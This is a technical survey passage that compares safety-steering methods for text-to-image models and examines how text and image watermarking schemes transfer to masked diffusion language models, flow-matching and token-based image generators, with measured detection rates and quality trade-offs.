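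The two generators also differed in where steering worked. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered only the text component, 2.2% of Z-Image's images were unsafe, fewer than when they steered both components, and its CLIP score barely changed. On Infinity, steering only the text component left 30.4% of images unsafe, almost as many as with no steering. Steering only the image component failed on both generators. The researchers conclude that steering both components works best, which is true of Infinity but doubtful for Z-Image.

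The text-only result on Infinity suggests that Poppi and colleagues' translated vectors, which also act on text alone, may not work on an autoregressive generator. But that test used the gate and half-strength setting listed for steering both components, and stronger steering might have worked. Infinity's encoder is also a fine-tuned version of T5, which Poppi and colleagues steered successfully in FLUX. Running their vectors on Infinity at several strengths would show whether the generator or the setting caused the poor result.

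### Distilled models and the choice of layer

SHIFT (Konovalova et al.) steers FLUX by changing its activations instead of using guidance, so it also works on the distilled version. An earlier activation-steering method added vectors to the outputs of cross-attention layers, but FLUX has no such layers. SHIFT instead changes the text tokens after they leave a whole transformer block, and separately changes the summary vector from CLIP. Every transformer has block outputs, so they are easier to find in a new network than cross-attention outputs.

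The choice also follows from how a block works. A block receives a state X and adds an update R, so its output is X + R. Let X⁺ and R⁺ be the state and update for a prompt with some concept, and X⁻ and R⁻ those for the same prompt without it. Correcting only the update changes X⁺ + R⁺ to X⁺ + R⁻, which still differs from the desired X⁻ + R⁻ by X⁺ − X⁻, the difference introduced by earlier blocks. Correcting the block's output removes both this difference and the one in the update.

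On FLUX.1-schnell, SHIFT reduced exposed body parts from 612 to 105, while FID rose only from 31.6 to 31.9. The best ported erasure method in the same test, Concept Ablation, left 342. When SHIFT suppressed seven categories of harm at once, the share of inappropriate images fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. Konovalova and colleagues scale each steering vector by how closely the prompt resembles its concept, so a vector for violence hardly affects an unrelated prompt.

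They computed the vectors at the first sampling step and reused them at all the others, which worked about as well as computing new ones for each step. Shnaidman and colleagues needed only one pass over the prompt to find a direction that worked throughout denoising. In both methods the vector acts mostly on the prompt's tokens, which do not change while the output is generated. That may be why neither method needs a separate vector for each noise level or proportion of hidden tokens.

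Konovalova and colleagues also moved vectors from the distilled FLUX.1-schnell to the slower FLUX.1-dev with no mapping. Body-part detections fell from 605 to 156, close to the 152 with FLUX.1-dev's own vectors. Copying worked here, unlike between LLaDA and Llama 3, presumably because the two FLUX models are closely related and still share most of their coordinates. They did not test copying from FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.1-schnell, the result a developer who distils a steered model would need.

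Even within one family, less closely related models can respond very differently to the same method. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, adapted several older methods to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, both flow-matching models. They counted a prompt as unsafe if any of its ten images was unsafe. SAFREE, which edits the prompt's text vectors, lowered the share of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion from 77.8% to 67.0% but raised it on FLUX from 54.0% to 61.3%. Another group's port of SAFREE helped somewhat in the nudity tests on FLUX described earlier, so part of the difference between the two models may come from how SAFREE was ported.

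Xue and colleagues argue that the best layer to steer depends on the network and the kind of harm. Their method, SafeDIG, scores candidate layers before any training, then trains a sparse autoencoder at the chosen layer to represent each activation with a small number of active features. To cover a new category of harm, it keeps the features and retrains only the part that turns them back into activations. The middle blocks, where text and image tokens first mix, often gave the best results. The text encoder's features carried over less well to new kinds of harm, and the later blocks were more sensitive to steering because they also control texture and layout. SafeDIG reduced the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image within ten tries to 38.0% on FLUX and 55.4% on Stable Diffusion.

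### Gradients from an outside model

Guidance and activation steering both rely on what the generator itself knows about unsafe content. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, take that knowledge from another model instead. At each step, their method estimates the finished latent from the unfinished one, xₜ:

- diffusion: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ
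- flow matching: x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v̂

The decoder turns this estimate into a picture, and the outside model scores it. One version uses CLIP to compare the picture with 17 words for nudity and with the names of 100 ordinary things. Another prompts a vision-language model to say whether the picture contains nudity and compares the logits for "Yes" and "No". If the probability of unsafe content exceeds 50%, the sampler adds fresh noise and moves the latent in the direction that lowers the score. The algorithm holds the generator's prediction fixed during this step, so the gradient passes through the decoder and the outside model but not through the generator.

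The outside model can recognize content in the estimate early in generation. A celebrity's face was already visible at step 10 of 50. The GuardPaint filter, which decodes the noisy latent directly, can't recognize content until much later. Removing the predicted noise before decoding probably accounts for much of the difference.

The method looks easy to adapt from diffusion to flow matching, because only the formula for x̂₀ changes. Tan and colleagues tested the CLIP version on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, using four sets of adversarial prompts for sexual content.

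| Test | Version 1.4, before | Version 1.4, steered | Version 3, before | Version 3, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D, unsafe | 93.4% | 10.5% | 70.1% | 22.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell, unsafe | 74.7% | 10.1% | 62.0% | 21.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion, unsafe | 95.2% | 15.5% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, unsafe | 67.6% | 21.8% | 57.0% | 17.6% |
| Harmless captions, FID | 20.5 | 20.7 | 29.0 | 56.3 |

The safety effect carries over well, but steering no longer preserves image quality. Tan and colleagues call the loss on version 3 slight, although FID nearly doubles. The CLIP score drops only from 32.0 to 31.3, so the pictures still match the captions but look different. This fits Tan and colleagues' remark that steering sometimes adds fine-grained texture.

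The method changes a picture only when the outside model, CLIP, flags it, which should rarely happen with harmless captions. A doubling of FID therefore suggests that CLIP often flagged harmless unfinished pictures from version 3. Counting these false positives would test this explanation. Flow matching may not be the cause, since version 3 also has a different network, decoder and text encoders.

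The outside model also slows image generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the time per image rose from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model. But a developer can forbid a new subject by typing its name, and can keep the same outside model when the generator changes.

Tan and colleagues present the method as suitable for any generator that works in continuous time. This leaves out token models, because the sampler can't nudge a token slightly towards safety. In next-scale and masked generators, whose drafts a developer can decode early, the sampler could instead draw several candidates for the next map or round and keep the one that the outside model scores as safest. This would still use the outside model but replace the gradient with a search, and each extra candidate would need decoding and scoring.

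## Do text watermarks carry over to masked diffusion language models?

Like steering, text watermarking happens while the model generates text. Google watermarks Gemini's text this way, and Anthropic has announced a watermark for future versions of Claude, according to *TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026). Most text watermarks are designed for models that write from left to right.

### The green-list scheme

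John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023. For each new token, the sampler does three things:

1. It takes the last few tokens, often just one, and combines them with a secret key in a hash, a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the hash to select a share γ of the vocabulary, usually a quarter or a half, as the green list.
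3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then draws a token as usual.

The detector needs only the text, the key and the tokenizer. It recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. If G of n tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Unwatermarked text should contain about γn green tokens, and z measures how many standard deviations the observed count lies above that. A threshold of 2.3 wrongly flags about 1% of unwatermarked texts.

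Only the marking step depends on the order of generation. When a masked model commits a token, the token to its left may still be hidden, and then the sampler has nothing to hash. The detector runs on the finished text, where every token is in place, so it checks all positions, including those the sampler couldn't mark.

Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 80% of marked tokens are green. The table compares left-to-right generation with a sampler that commits one token at a time in random order.

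| Order, and tokens in the hash | Tokens the sampler can mark | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, any number | 200 | 160 | 8.5 |
| Random, one preceding token | 100 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Random, four preceding tokens | 40 | 112 | 1.7 |

If the model fills in tokens in random order, a watermark with a one-token hash can mark a token only when its left neighbour is already filled in, which happens half the time. With a four-token hash, all four tokens to the left must already be filled in, which happens one time in five. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would still find about 98% of watermarked replies with the one-token hash, but only about a quarter with the four-token hash.

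The example assumes that unmarked tokens are green half the time, that tokens turn green independently, and that nobody edits the text. It also ignores the first few positions, where the prompt supplies the context. The 80% is the most doubtful assumption, because the sampler has few plausible alternatives when a word is predictable. Committing several tokens per round makes it even more doubtful, since neighbouring tokens committed together are chosen without conditioning on each other.

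Real samplers often fill in tokens in an order closer to left-to-right. *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that when LLaDA committed its most confident predictions first, 67% of tokens had their left neighbour already in place. That would give a z of about 5.7 in the example, enough to detect nearly every reply. But in the paper's tests, applying the green-list scheme directly to LLaDA and Dream detected only 50% to 71% of replies at a 1% false-positive rate. The shortfall suggests that many tokens left much less room for a mark than the example assumes.

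### Schemes that ignore order

The simplest solution is to leave out the context. Unigram uses one fixed green list for every position in every text, so the order of generation doesn't matter and z stays at 8.5 in the example. PatternMark divides the vocabulary into fixed groups and favours them in a pattern, for example alternating between two groups. Its detector counts how often the pattern occurs.

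Unigram's drawback is a less reliable test. The formula for z treats the green list as random, but a Unigram developer draws it only once. If the list happens to contain many common words, ordinary writing looks marked. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 keys on 10,000 unmarked texts, with a threshold meant to flag 1%. With the worst key, Unigram flagged 17%. The worst rate was 1.7% when the list depended on the preceding token and 1.1% when it depended on the preceding two.

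A fixed list is also easier to steal. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, an attacker can reconstruct Unigram's list almost exactly, then remove the watermark or forge it in text the model never wrote. They consider PatternMark less secure for the same reason. Context-based lists are safer, although attackers have broken those that depend on very few tokens.

### Averaging over missing neighbours

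Gloaguen and colleagues keep the context and estimate whatever is missing, using the probabilities that the model already predicts for hidden positions. Let g(u, v) be 1 if token v is green after token u, and 0 otherwise. With a one-token context, the sampler adds this amount to the logit of token v at position i:

δ · [ Σ pᵢ₋₁(u) · g(u, v) + Σ pᵢ₊₁(w) · g(v, w) ], summed over all tokens u and w

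The first sum is the probability that v will be green. If the model expects "the" on the left with 70% probability and "a" with 30%, and "dog" is green only after "the", then "dog" gets a boost of 0.7δ. Once the left neighbour is fixed, this sum gives the original green-list rule. The second sum favours tokens that would make the likely next token green.

The detector stays the same. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the method on 600 replies of up to 300 tokens, with the tokens generated in random order (for LLaDA, within blocks of 25). The table shows detection at a 1% false-positive rate and log-perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text (lower is better). The last column gives the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

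| Model | Watermark | Detected | Log-perplexity | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | none | – | 1.56 | 59.4% |
| LLaDA | direct reuse | 63% | 1.93 | 55.5% |
| LLaDA | averaging | 99% | 1.90 | 56.0% |
| Dream | none | – | 1.94 | 50.4% |
| Dream | direct reuse | 49% | 2.27 | 35.8% |
| Dream | averaging | 99% | 2.32 | 50.1% |

Averaging makes the watermark detectable in far more replies than direct reuse does, and it raises perplexity by about the same amount. With averaging, about 50 tokens were as detectable as 350 with direct reuse. The watermark still lowered LLaDA's score on the general-knowledge benchmark from 65.0% to 55.1%.

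Contrary to what the example above suggests, direct reuse detected more replies with a two-token context (83% on LLaDA and 70% on Dream) than with a one-token context, even though both preceding tokens are in place less often than the last one alone. The researchers used a stronger bias for the longer context, which may explain the difference.

Committing more tokens per round makes this watermark stronger because its derivation assumes the model draws the whole sequence at once. The watermark also works when the model fills a gap in existing text, where detection again reached 99%. The extra computation took about 9 milliseconds per token, and an optimized version ran about as fast as the simpler watermarks.

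### Predicted and two-sided context

When the left neighbour is hidden, DMark hashes the model's most likely token for that position instead of using an average. Early in sampling this guess is often wrong, and a wrong guess selects the wrong green list.

DMark's second idea is to favour tokens that would make the right neighbour green, if that neighbour is already in place. This recovers the signal that direct reuse loses, because whichever token in a neighbouring pair is committed second can now be chosen to suit the first. In the example, z returns to 8.5 for any order that commits one token at a time, provided enough plausible words satisfy both neighbours at once.

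Wu and colleagues tested each idea separately on replies of about 200 tokens, again at a 1% false-positive rate. They used two datasets, one of questions and one of web text for the model to continue.

| Method | LLaDA, questions | LLaDA, web text | Dream, questions | Dream, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 65.0% | 49.6% | 59.5% | 54.4% |
| Predicted left neighbour | 76.0% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 70.3% |
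| Two-sided context | 88.0% | 74.2% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Both | 99.2% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 97.2% |

The two-sided context contributes more than the prediction. In the hardest case, LLaDA on web text, the combined method detected 80.0% of watermarked texts at a 0.5% false-positive rate and 98.4% at 5%. On the same task, increasing the bias δ raised both detection and perplexity. Detection was 27.6% with a perplexity of 2.9 at δ = 1, 92.0% with 4.0 at δ = 2, and 100% with 7.6 at δ = 5.

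To find suitable tokens quickly, DMark stores in advance whether each token is green after every possible preceding token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion entries. *LR-DWM* (Raban, Fetaya and Chechik, 2026) reports that DMark's peak graphics memory was nearly double that of the unmarked model, and that the averaging method was noticeably slower than generation without a watermark.

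Their own method, LR-DWM, needs neither the table nor predictions. It gives each token two green lists, one hashed from the left neighbour and one from the right, using separate keys. The sampler applies whichever lists are available, and the detector checks every token against both. A token scores +1 if it is on both lists, 0 if on one and −1 if on neither.

LR-DWM's simpler design should weaken the signal, but the measured difference from DMark was negligible. In the example, the detector makes 400 checks, but only the later token of each pair can be chosen based on the earlier one. Half the checks are therefore at chance level, and z is 6.0, between the values for direct reuse and two-sided DMark. In measurements on LLaDA at 99% detection, perplexity was 3.32 with LR-DWM and 3.28 with DMark. Time and memory use stayed close to those of the unmarked model.

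Raban and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.14 for averaging, but their comparison with DMark and LR-DWM is unfair to averaging. They ran it with random sampling, which already produces worse text from LLaDA, while the other two methods used the most likely token. Averaging can't work when the sampler always picks the most likely token, because it reweights probabilities after all the probability has gone to that token. DMark and LR-DWM still work because they change the logits before the sampler picks the highest.

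### Marking through the order of decoding

*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) embeds the watermark through the order in which tokens are unmasked, which the model leaves free. A secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves. Tokens from one half count as matches at odd positions, and tokens from the other half count at even positions. At each step the model proposes a token for every hidden position, and the sampler commits the highest-confidence proposal that matches, or the highest-confidence proposal overall if none matches. The positions still hidden get new proposals at the next step, and some of those will match. The detector counts the matches and computes the same z-score, with γ = 0.5.

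This watermark is a redesign with no counterpart in an autoregressive model, which fills only one position at a time. It never changes the model's probabilities directly, but it can still change what the model writes, even if the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose two positions remain and each proposal matches the watermark half the time. The sampler finds a match to commit in three cases out of four, then draws again for the other position, which matches half the time. The average is therefore 1.25 matches instead of 1.

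With a threshold of z = 4, dgMARK detected 93% to 96% of watermarked news continuations from LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. On story prompts, it detected 98% for LLaDA but only 73% for LLaDA 1.5 and 68% for Dream. The false-positive rates for the last two were 0.4% and 0.7%, far above the 0.003% or so expected at this threshold. Like Unigram, dgMARK relies on a fixed division of the vocabulary, so its z-scores may be unreliable for the same reason.

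A stronger version looks one step ahead by running the model again for each of the best few candidates and counting how many proposals would match next. Every step then takes several times as much compute. The watermark is also vulnerable to insertions and deletions, which turn odd positions into even ones. Hong and No therefore also score overlapping windows of text and treat unusually few matches as evidence of a watermark too.

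### Marking several tokens jointly

TIDEmark, from November 2026, watermarks each block of 32 tokens as a unit. The key and the block's number select one of 256 secret states. Each state assigns a random score to every pair of tokens at linked positions, and the sampler favours combinations with high scores.

This can leave the probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, and the sampler always chooses "big" in half the states and "large" in the other half. Someone without the key sees each word half the time, but the detector has access to the state, and the word always matches it. TIDEmark does this for a whole block by solving a multi-marginal optimal transport problem. The solution is the joint distribution with the highest expected score that, averaged over all states, gives each token its original probability at each position. TIDEmark keeps only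 20 candidate tokens per position and links the positions in a simple tree, so the computation grows in proportion to the block's length.

In the main version, the model first completes the block, and the sampler then redraws each token from the probabilities saved when it was last written. This suits newer masked models such as LLaDA 2.1, which can revise committed tokens and so erase a mark made earlier. But redrawing can break up phrases. If the model gave "New" and "Los" similar probabilities, chose "New" and then wrote "York" with certainty, a redraw may produce "Los York", even though each position keeps its original probabilities.

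Luxembourg and colleagues compared several watermarking schemes on LLaDA at a 5% false-positive rate. "Green list by position" hashes the position number instead of neighbouring tokens. The tilted version of TIDEmark favours high scores more strongly than the standard version, but it loses the guarantee about probabilities. They measured quality by overlap with reference summaries for news and by similarity to the reference program for code.

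| Method | News, detected | News, quality | Code, detected | Code, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 26.9 | – | 58.0 |
| Green list by position | 59.5% | 26.1 | 15.0% | 55.8 |
| PatternMark | 56.5% | 26.5 | 27.5% | 58.5 |
| dgMARK | 91.0% | 26.3 | 29.0% | 55.5 |
| TIDEmark | 63.5% | 26.4 | 52.1% | 55.3 |
| TIDEmark, tilted | 89.0% | 26.3 | 82.4% | 51.9 |

dgMARK is slightly ahead on news, and TIDEmark is clearly ahead on code, where few tokens leave any choice. But similarity to a reference understates the harm to programs. On a benchmark that runs the code, LLaDA 2.1 solved 84.2% of problems without a mark. With untilted TIDEmark it solved 79.3%, but the detector found only 14.6% of the programs. Tilting raised detection to 80.5% and cut the share of solved problems to 34.8%.

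Marking completed blocks took 1.085 times as long as the unmarked reference. A version that marks tokens as the model commits them took 1.268 times as long, because it has to solve the transport problem repeatedly.

The same researchers tested how well the marks survive editing. When they randomly deleted 20% of the words in answers to financial questions, DMark detected 91.5% of the answers, a strongly tilted TIDEmark 74.5%, and dgMARK and LR-DWM 21% each. When they substituted words instead, TIDEmark detected the most, at 95.5%. These rankings are uncertain because the methods ran at different strengths. On news summaries, DMark lowered the quality score by 3.7 points and LR-DWM by 0.7. In tests by its developers, LR-DWM at a stronger setting detected 98.8% of texts after 10% deletion.

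After another language model rewrote the text, no method worked well, and each detected at most 20.5% of the financial answers. Paraphrasing also defeats many watermarks for autoregressive models, so this weakness is not a failure of transfer.

### Which guarantees survive

The false-positive rate is valid whenever the original green-list test's is, because averaging changes only how the sampler chooses tokens, which doesn't affect text written by a person. The detector still has to count each repeated context-token pair only once, because repetitions are not independent evidence.

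Other schemes set their thresholds from samples of unmarked text, so the false-positive rate holds only for similar text. LR-DWM needs sampled thresholds because its neighbouring scores share tokens and are therefore not quite independent. TIDEmark has a test that needs no samples, but its published comparisons use sampled thresholds and check them on the same texts. When Luxembourg and colleagues took thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on one dataset and applied them to another, the actual rate ranged from 1.5% to 10.1% and was highest on code.

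Keeping the text distribution unchanged is harder, and the green-list scheme never did so. Scott Aaronson's watermark preserves the distribution of each token, on average over keys. It uses the hash to generate the random numbers for sampling instead of favouring tokens on a list. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted it to LLaDA by marking only tokens whose context was already in place. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of watermarked replies detected was about 30 percentage points lower than with a weak version of their own watermark. TIDEmark guarantees an unchanged distribution at each position in a completed block, but not for the text as a whole. The guarantee doesn't extend to the version that marks tokens as the model commits them, because earlier marked tokens influence later predictions.

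The detectors for all the schemes above still work without the model, although TIDEmark's also needs to know where the reply started and how long the blocks were. GaussMark, by contrast, adds secret random noise to some of the model's weights, and its detector has to run the model on the text to look for the effect. A masked model can't calculate the exact probability of a text, so Gloaguen and colleagues had to use an approximation, and GaussMark was less detectable than their method at the same text quality. But unlike a mark that the sampler adds, GaussMark's stays in place when a developer publishes the weights.

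## Do image watermarks carry over from diffusion to other generators?

Developers can put an image watermark in the noise a generator starts from, the tokens it chooses, the weights of the generator or its decoder, or the pixels of the output image. Only diffusion and flow-matching models have starting noise, and only autoregressive and masked models have tokens, so a developer who switches between these groups has to replace a watermark in the noise or tokens. Watermarks in the weights or pixels should transfer more easily, because nearly every image generator has a decoder and all of them produce pixels.

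### Marks in the starting noise

Yuxin Wen and colleagues introduced the Tree-Ring watermark in 2023. The sampler draws ordinary noise and takes its Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. It overwrites a circular region of the transform with a secret pattern of rings, transforms the result back, and generates the picture from this altered noise. The detector has to recover the noise to find the mark, so it encodes the picture into a latent, runs the sampler backwards (a process called inversion), and checks for the rings.

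Gaussian Shading, from 2024, hides a message in the signs of the noise instead. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OSI*, write the starting noise as

starting noise = |z| · m

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise and m is a grid of +1s and −1s. The developer makes m by repeating the message across the whole latent and encrypting the result. The encrypted signs appear random, so without the key the marked noise looks like any other Gaussian noise. Tree-Ring's marked noise looks different from ordinary Gaussian noise because the rings change its statistics. The detector inverts the picture to recover the noise, reads the signs, decrypts them and combines the repeated copies of each bit.

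Inversion is never exact, because each sampling step uses the network's prediction for the noisier sample, while a backward step has to predict from the cleaner one. The detector also usually lacks the prompt and runs without classifier-free guidance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Chen and colleagues recovered 92.6% of signs from pictures made with a guidance scale of 1 and 83.1% from those made with a scale of 10.

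Gaussian Shading tolerates these errors because an error changes a number's sign only if it pushes the number past zero. At a guidance scale of 7.5, inversion recovered 85.6% of the signs, enough to detect every undistorted picture and 99.8% of distorted ones, with a false-positive rate of one in a million. Both kinds of noise mark are vulnerable to geometric distortions, according to *FARI* (2026), which describes a newer scheme, GaussMarker, that combines the two to compensate.

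### Inversion on flow-matching models

Moving a noise watermark to a flow-matching model requires only a new formula for the backward step, one that uses velocity in place of noise. Chen and colleagues ran Gaussian Shading on three versions of Stable Diffusion. The last column is an average over nine distortions.

| Model | Family | Numbers in the latent | Signs recovered | Signs recovered after distortion |
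|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Diffusion | 16,384 | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 65,536 | 78.5% | 61.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow matching | 262,144 | 76.0% | 58.1% |

Most of the drop on undistorted pictures occurs between the two diffusion models, so flow matching can't be the main cause. The sampler matters more. On SDXL, inversion recovered 85.2% of the signs with the same simple sampler in both directions, but only 66.1% with a more elaborate one.

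The newer model's watermark may be no weaker despite its lower share of correct signs, because it has sixteen times as many signs to use. Assuming an ideal error-correcting code, Chen and colleagues calculate that each position can carry 0.0767 bits after distortion on version 2.1 and 0.0190 bits on version 3.5. Multiplied by the size of the latent, that gives about 1,260 bits per picture for the diffusion model and 4,980 for the flow-matching one. Both totals are upper limits based on an average, which could hide a distortion that erases the watermark completely.

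Tree-Ring gives a less encouraging result. In *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks*, Umrajkar and Singh (2025) compared FLUX.1-dev with Stable Diffusion 2.1. On undistorted images, the detector found every FLUX watermark at a 1% false-positive rate, even without the prompt. The relative error in the recovered noise was 0.30 on FLUX and 0.35 on Stable Diffusion, and knowing the prompt lowered it to 0.23 on FLUX but hardly changed it on Stable Diffusion. But blurring the images or adding noise raised the error on FLUX to about 1.3, which is worse than the error of 1 from guessing all zeros.

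Umrajkar and Singh blame FLUX's joint attention, its T5 encoder and above all the straight paths of rectified flow, which they say discard information that inversion needs. But on undistorted pictures they recovered FLUX's noise more accurately than Stable Diffusion's, which is evidence against the last explanation. A straight path should also be the easiest to reverse, because the velocity is the same at both ends of every step. More likely, the distorted picture encodes to a latent that FLUX would rarely produce, and the velocities predicted from that latent lead to the wrong noise.

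Few-step generators such as FLUX.1-schnell are probably harder to invert, though neither study tested one. Each of their steps is larger, so the prediction can change more between the start and end of a step.

A trained extractor could avoid that problem. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the generator and its encoder to predict the signs in a single pass, using about 72,000 images with known starting noise. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this raised the share of correct signs from 76.0% to 79.8% on undistorted images and from 58.1% to 63.5% on distorted ones. It also used about a twentieth of the computation. The extractor learns from whatever the generator produces, so a developer could train one for a few-step model. Each new generator needs its own extractor, and training the one for Stable Diffusion 2.1 took 15 hours on eight graphics processors. In *RAIN*, Li (2026) proposes a much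 smaller extractor that doesn't need the prompt and uses 47 times less computation than earlier one-step methods.

### One code for text and noise

Gaussian Shading has a weakness if the developer encrypts every picture's message with the same key, because pictures with the same message then start from noise values with the same signs. Pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024, solve this. They are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. The developer draws a new codeword for each output, and the key holder can still recognize it after many of its bits flip.

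Christ and Gunn applied the code to language models by treating text as a string of bits. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 70% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 there, the sampler always writes 1, and if it has a 0, the sampler writes 1 40% of the time. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 70%. But the text often differs from the codeword, especially where the model is nearly certain what comes next.

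Starting noise is a better carrier because each value is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sampler can copy the codeword exactly into the signs, and errors enter only at inversion. According to *PGID* (2026), the decoder takes into account how certain each recovered value is and sets a separate detection threshold for each image. Using ordinary inversion on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Chen and colleagues recovered a 1,024-bit message without errors from undistorted images and with 97.4% of its bits correct after distortion. The code therefore carries over directly from text to diffusion, although the method of embedding it is completely different.

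### Green lists for image tokens

A row-by-row model starts with only the prompt, and a masked generator starts every image with the same grid of hidden tokens, so neither has starting noise to watermark. Both models introduce randomness later, when they sample each token, and a detector can't recover the random numbers by inversion because many numbers would have produced the same token.

Jovanović and colleagues therefore moved the green-list watermark from text to image tokens. The sampler needs no changes, but the detector has to encode the picture to recover the tokens, and some come back different. Tokenizers are trained to reconstruct nearly the same picture, which doesn't ensure that encoding a generated picture will give back its original tokens. A slight shift in a vector can move it closer to a neighbouring codebook entry. This is why only 66% of tokens matched exactly in the earlier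 re-encoding test with Taming, an autoregressive model.

The effect on the z-score is larger than that figure suggests. Suppose an image has 256 tokens, a quarter of the codebook is green at each step, and 60% of the generated tokens are green. When the green list depends on the previous token, the watermark at a position is readable only if both tokens are recovered unchanged. If errors are independent, that happens at 0.66² = 44% of positions, and the rest are green at the chance rate of 25%. With one fixed green list, only the token itself has to match.

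| Picture | Matching tokens | z, list from previous token | z, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 100% | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Decoded and re-encoded | 66% | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 31% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Blur | 26% | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Crop | 1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At the threshold of 2.3 used for text, the mark should be easy to find in an untouched picture but hard to find in a compressed one. Measurements by Jovanović and colleagues fit this prediction. With a list based on the previous token, they detected the mark in 99% of untouched pictures, but in only 26% after changes such as blur, noise and compression, and in 1% after flips, crops and rotations.

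Their first remedy is to fine-tune the tokenizer. They keep the codebook and the original encoder, so the generator needs no retraining, and train the decoder D together with a copy of the encoder, E′, that only the detector uses. With ẑ for the codebook vectors of the generated tokens and a for a random distortion such as compression, the main loss is

‖ẑ − E′(a(D(ẑ)))‖²

A second term keeps the decoder's pictures close to the original ones. Fine-tuning raised the token match above 80% in most pictures without worsening FID.

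A flip or a crop moves everything to a different place in the token grid and needs a separate fix, so Jovanović and colleagues add a synchronization layer. They use an existing watermark to write a different short message into each quarter of the finished picture. The detector locates the four messages, works out how the picture was turned or cropped, reverses the change, and then looks for the green tokens. The layer can handle crops only if they keep one corner of the picture.

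The table shows the share of Taming's pictures detected at a 1% false-positive rate. TrustMark and WAM are marks added to the finished picture. "Redrawing" means that an attacker adds noise to the picture and has a diffusion model remove the noise.

| Watermark | Untouched | Blur, noise, compression | Flip, crop, rotation | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99% | 26% | 1% | 43% |
| + fine-tuned tokenizer | 100% | 92% | 1% | 70% |
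| + synchronization | 98% | 83% | 82% | 69% |
| TrustMark | 100% | 98% | 75% | 40% |
| WAM | 100% | 89% | 98% | 6% |

Synchronization makes the watermark somewhat less robust to blur and compression, because a damaged synchronization signal can make the detector reverse a change that never happened. An attacker could also destroy the signal first and then flip the picture, which would defeat the scheme.

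An advantage of using the same kind of watermark for text and images, rather than separate ones, is that a single test can cover both. Jovanović and colleagues ran such a test on Chameleon, a model that generates both, by adding up the green tokens from a text and its picture. When 10% of the text tokens had been randomly changed, detection rose from about 90% with the text alone to 100% with both. When the picture was badly damaged, the combined test did worse than the text alone.

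### Clusters, pairs and fixed lists

Other researchers leave the generator's tokenizer alone and choose green tokens so that re-encoding errors matter less. When re-encoding changes a token, the new one is usually similar. *ClusterMark* (Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the codebook into 64 clusters of similar entries and makes whole clusters green. The previous token's cluster, rather than the token itself, determines the green list, so a small error in either the previous or the current token often does no harm. An optional classifier, trained on distorted images, predicts the clusters more reliably than the original encoder.

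*Training-Free Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces IndexMark, which uses similarity in the opposite way. It pairs each codebook entry with a similar one and makes one of them green and the other red. After the model has generated all its tokens, IndexMark replaces red tokens with their green partners, though it can leave a red token in place where the model strongly preferred it. Because the paired tokens are similar, the replacement is hard to see, but the difference is also hard for the detector to find. Lukovnikov and colleagues tested both methods on the same autoregressive model, LlamaGen, at a 1% false-positive rate.

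| Method | Untouched | Strong JPEG | Blur | Noise | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, no clusters | 99.9% | 69.2% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 71.0% |
| IndexMark | 100% | 82.1% | 17.1% | 5.5% | 76.1% |
| Clusters | 100% | 95.6% | 66.3% | 36.9% | 97.7% |
| Clusters and classifier | 100% | 89.3% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 93.3% |

Tong and colleagues report average accuracies above 99% for IndexMark, but they used much milder distortions than those in the table. Their added noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.2, and their JPEG quality was 70 instead of 20. To handle cropping, their detector tries every possible alignment of the token grid and accepts the best, which also makes false positives more likely. With 64 alignments and a false-positive rate of 0.05% for each, the total could reach about 3%.

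How well clustering works also depends on the tokenizer. On RAR-XL, whose codebook has only 1,024 entries, clustering without the classifier detected the watermark in 10% of blurred pictures, compared with 65% for the fine-tuned tokenizer of Jovanović and colleagues. A small codebook may have too few near-duplicates to group. ClusterMark's results also call for caution because Lukovnikov and colleagues tried eight keys and kept the best. Some keys gave false positives on pictures with large plain areas, where the same pair of clusters occurs repeatedly.

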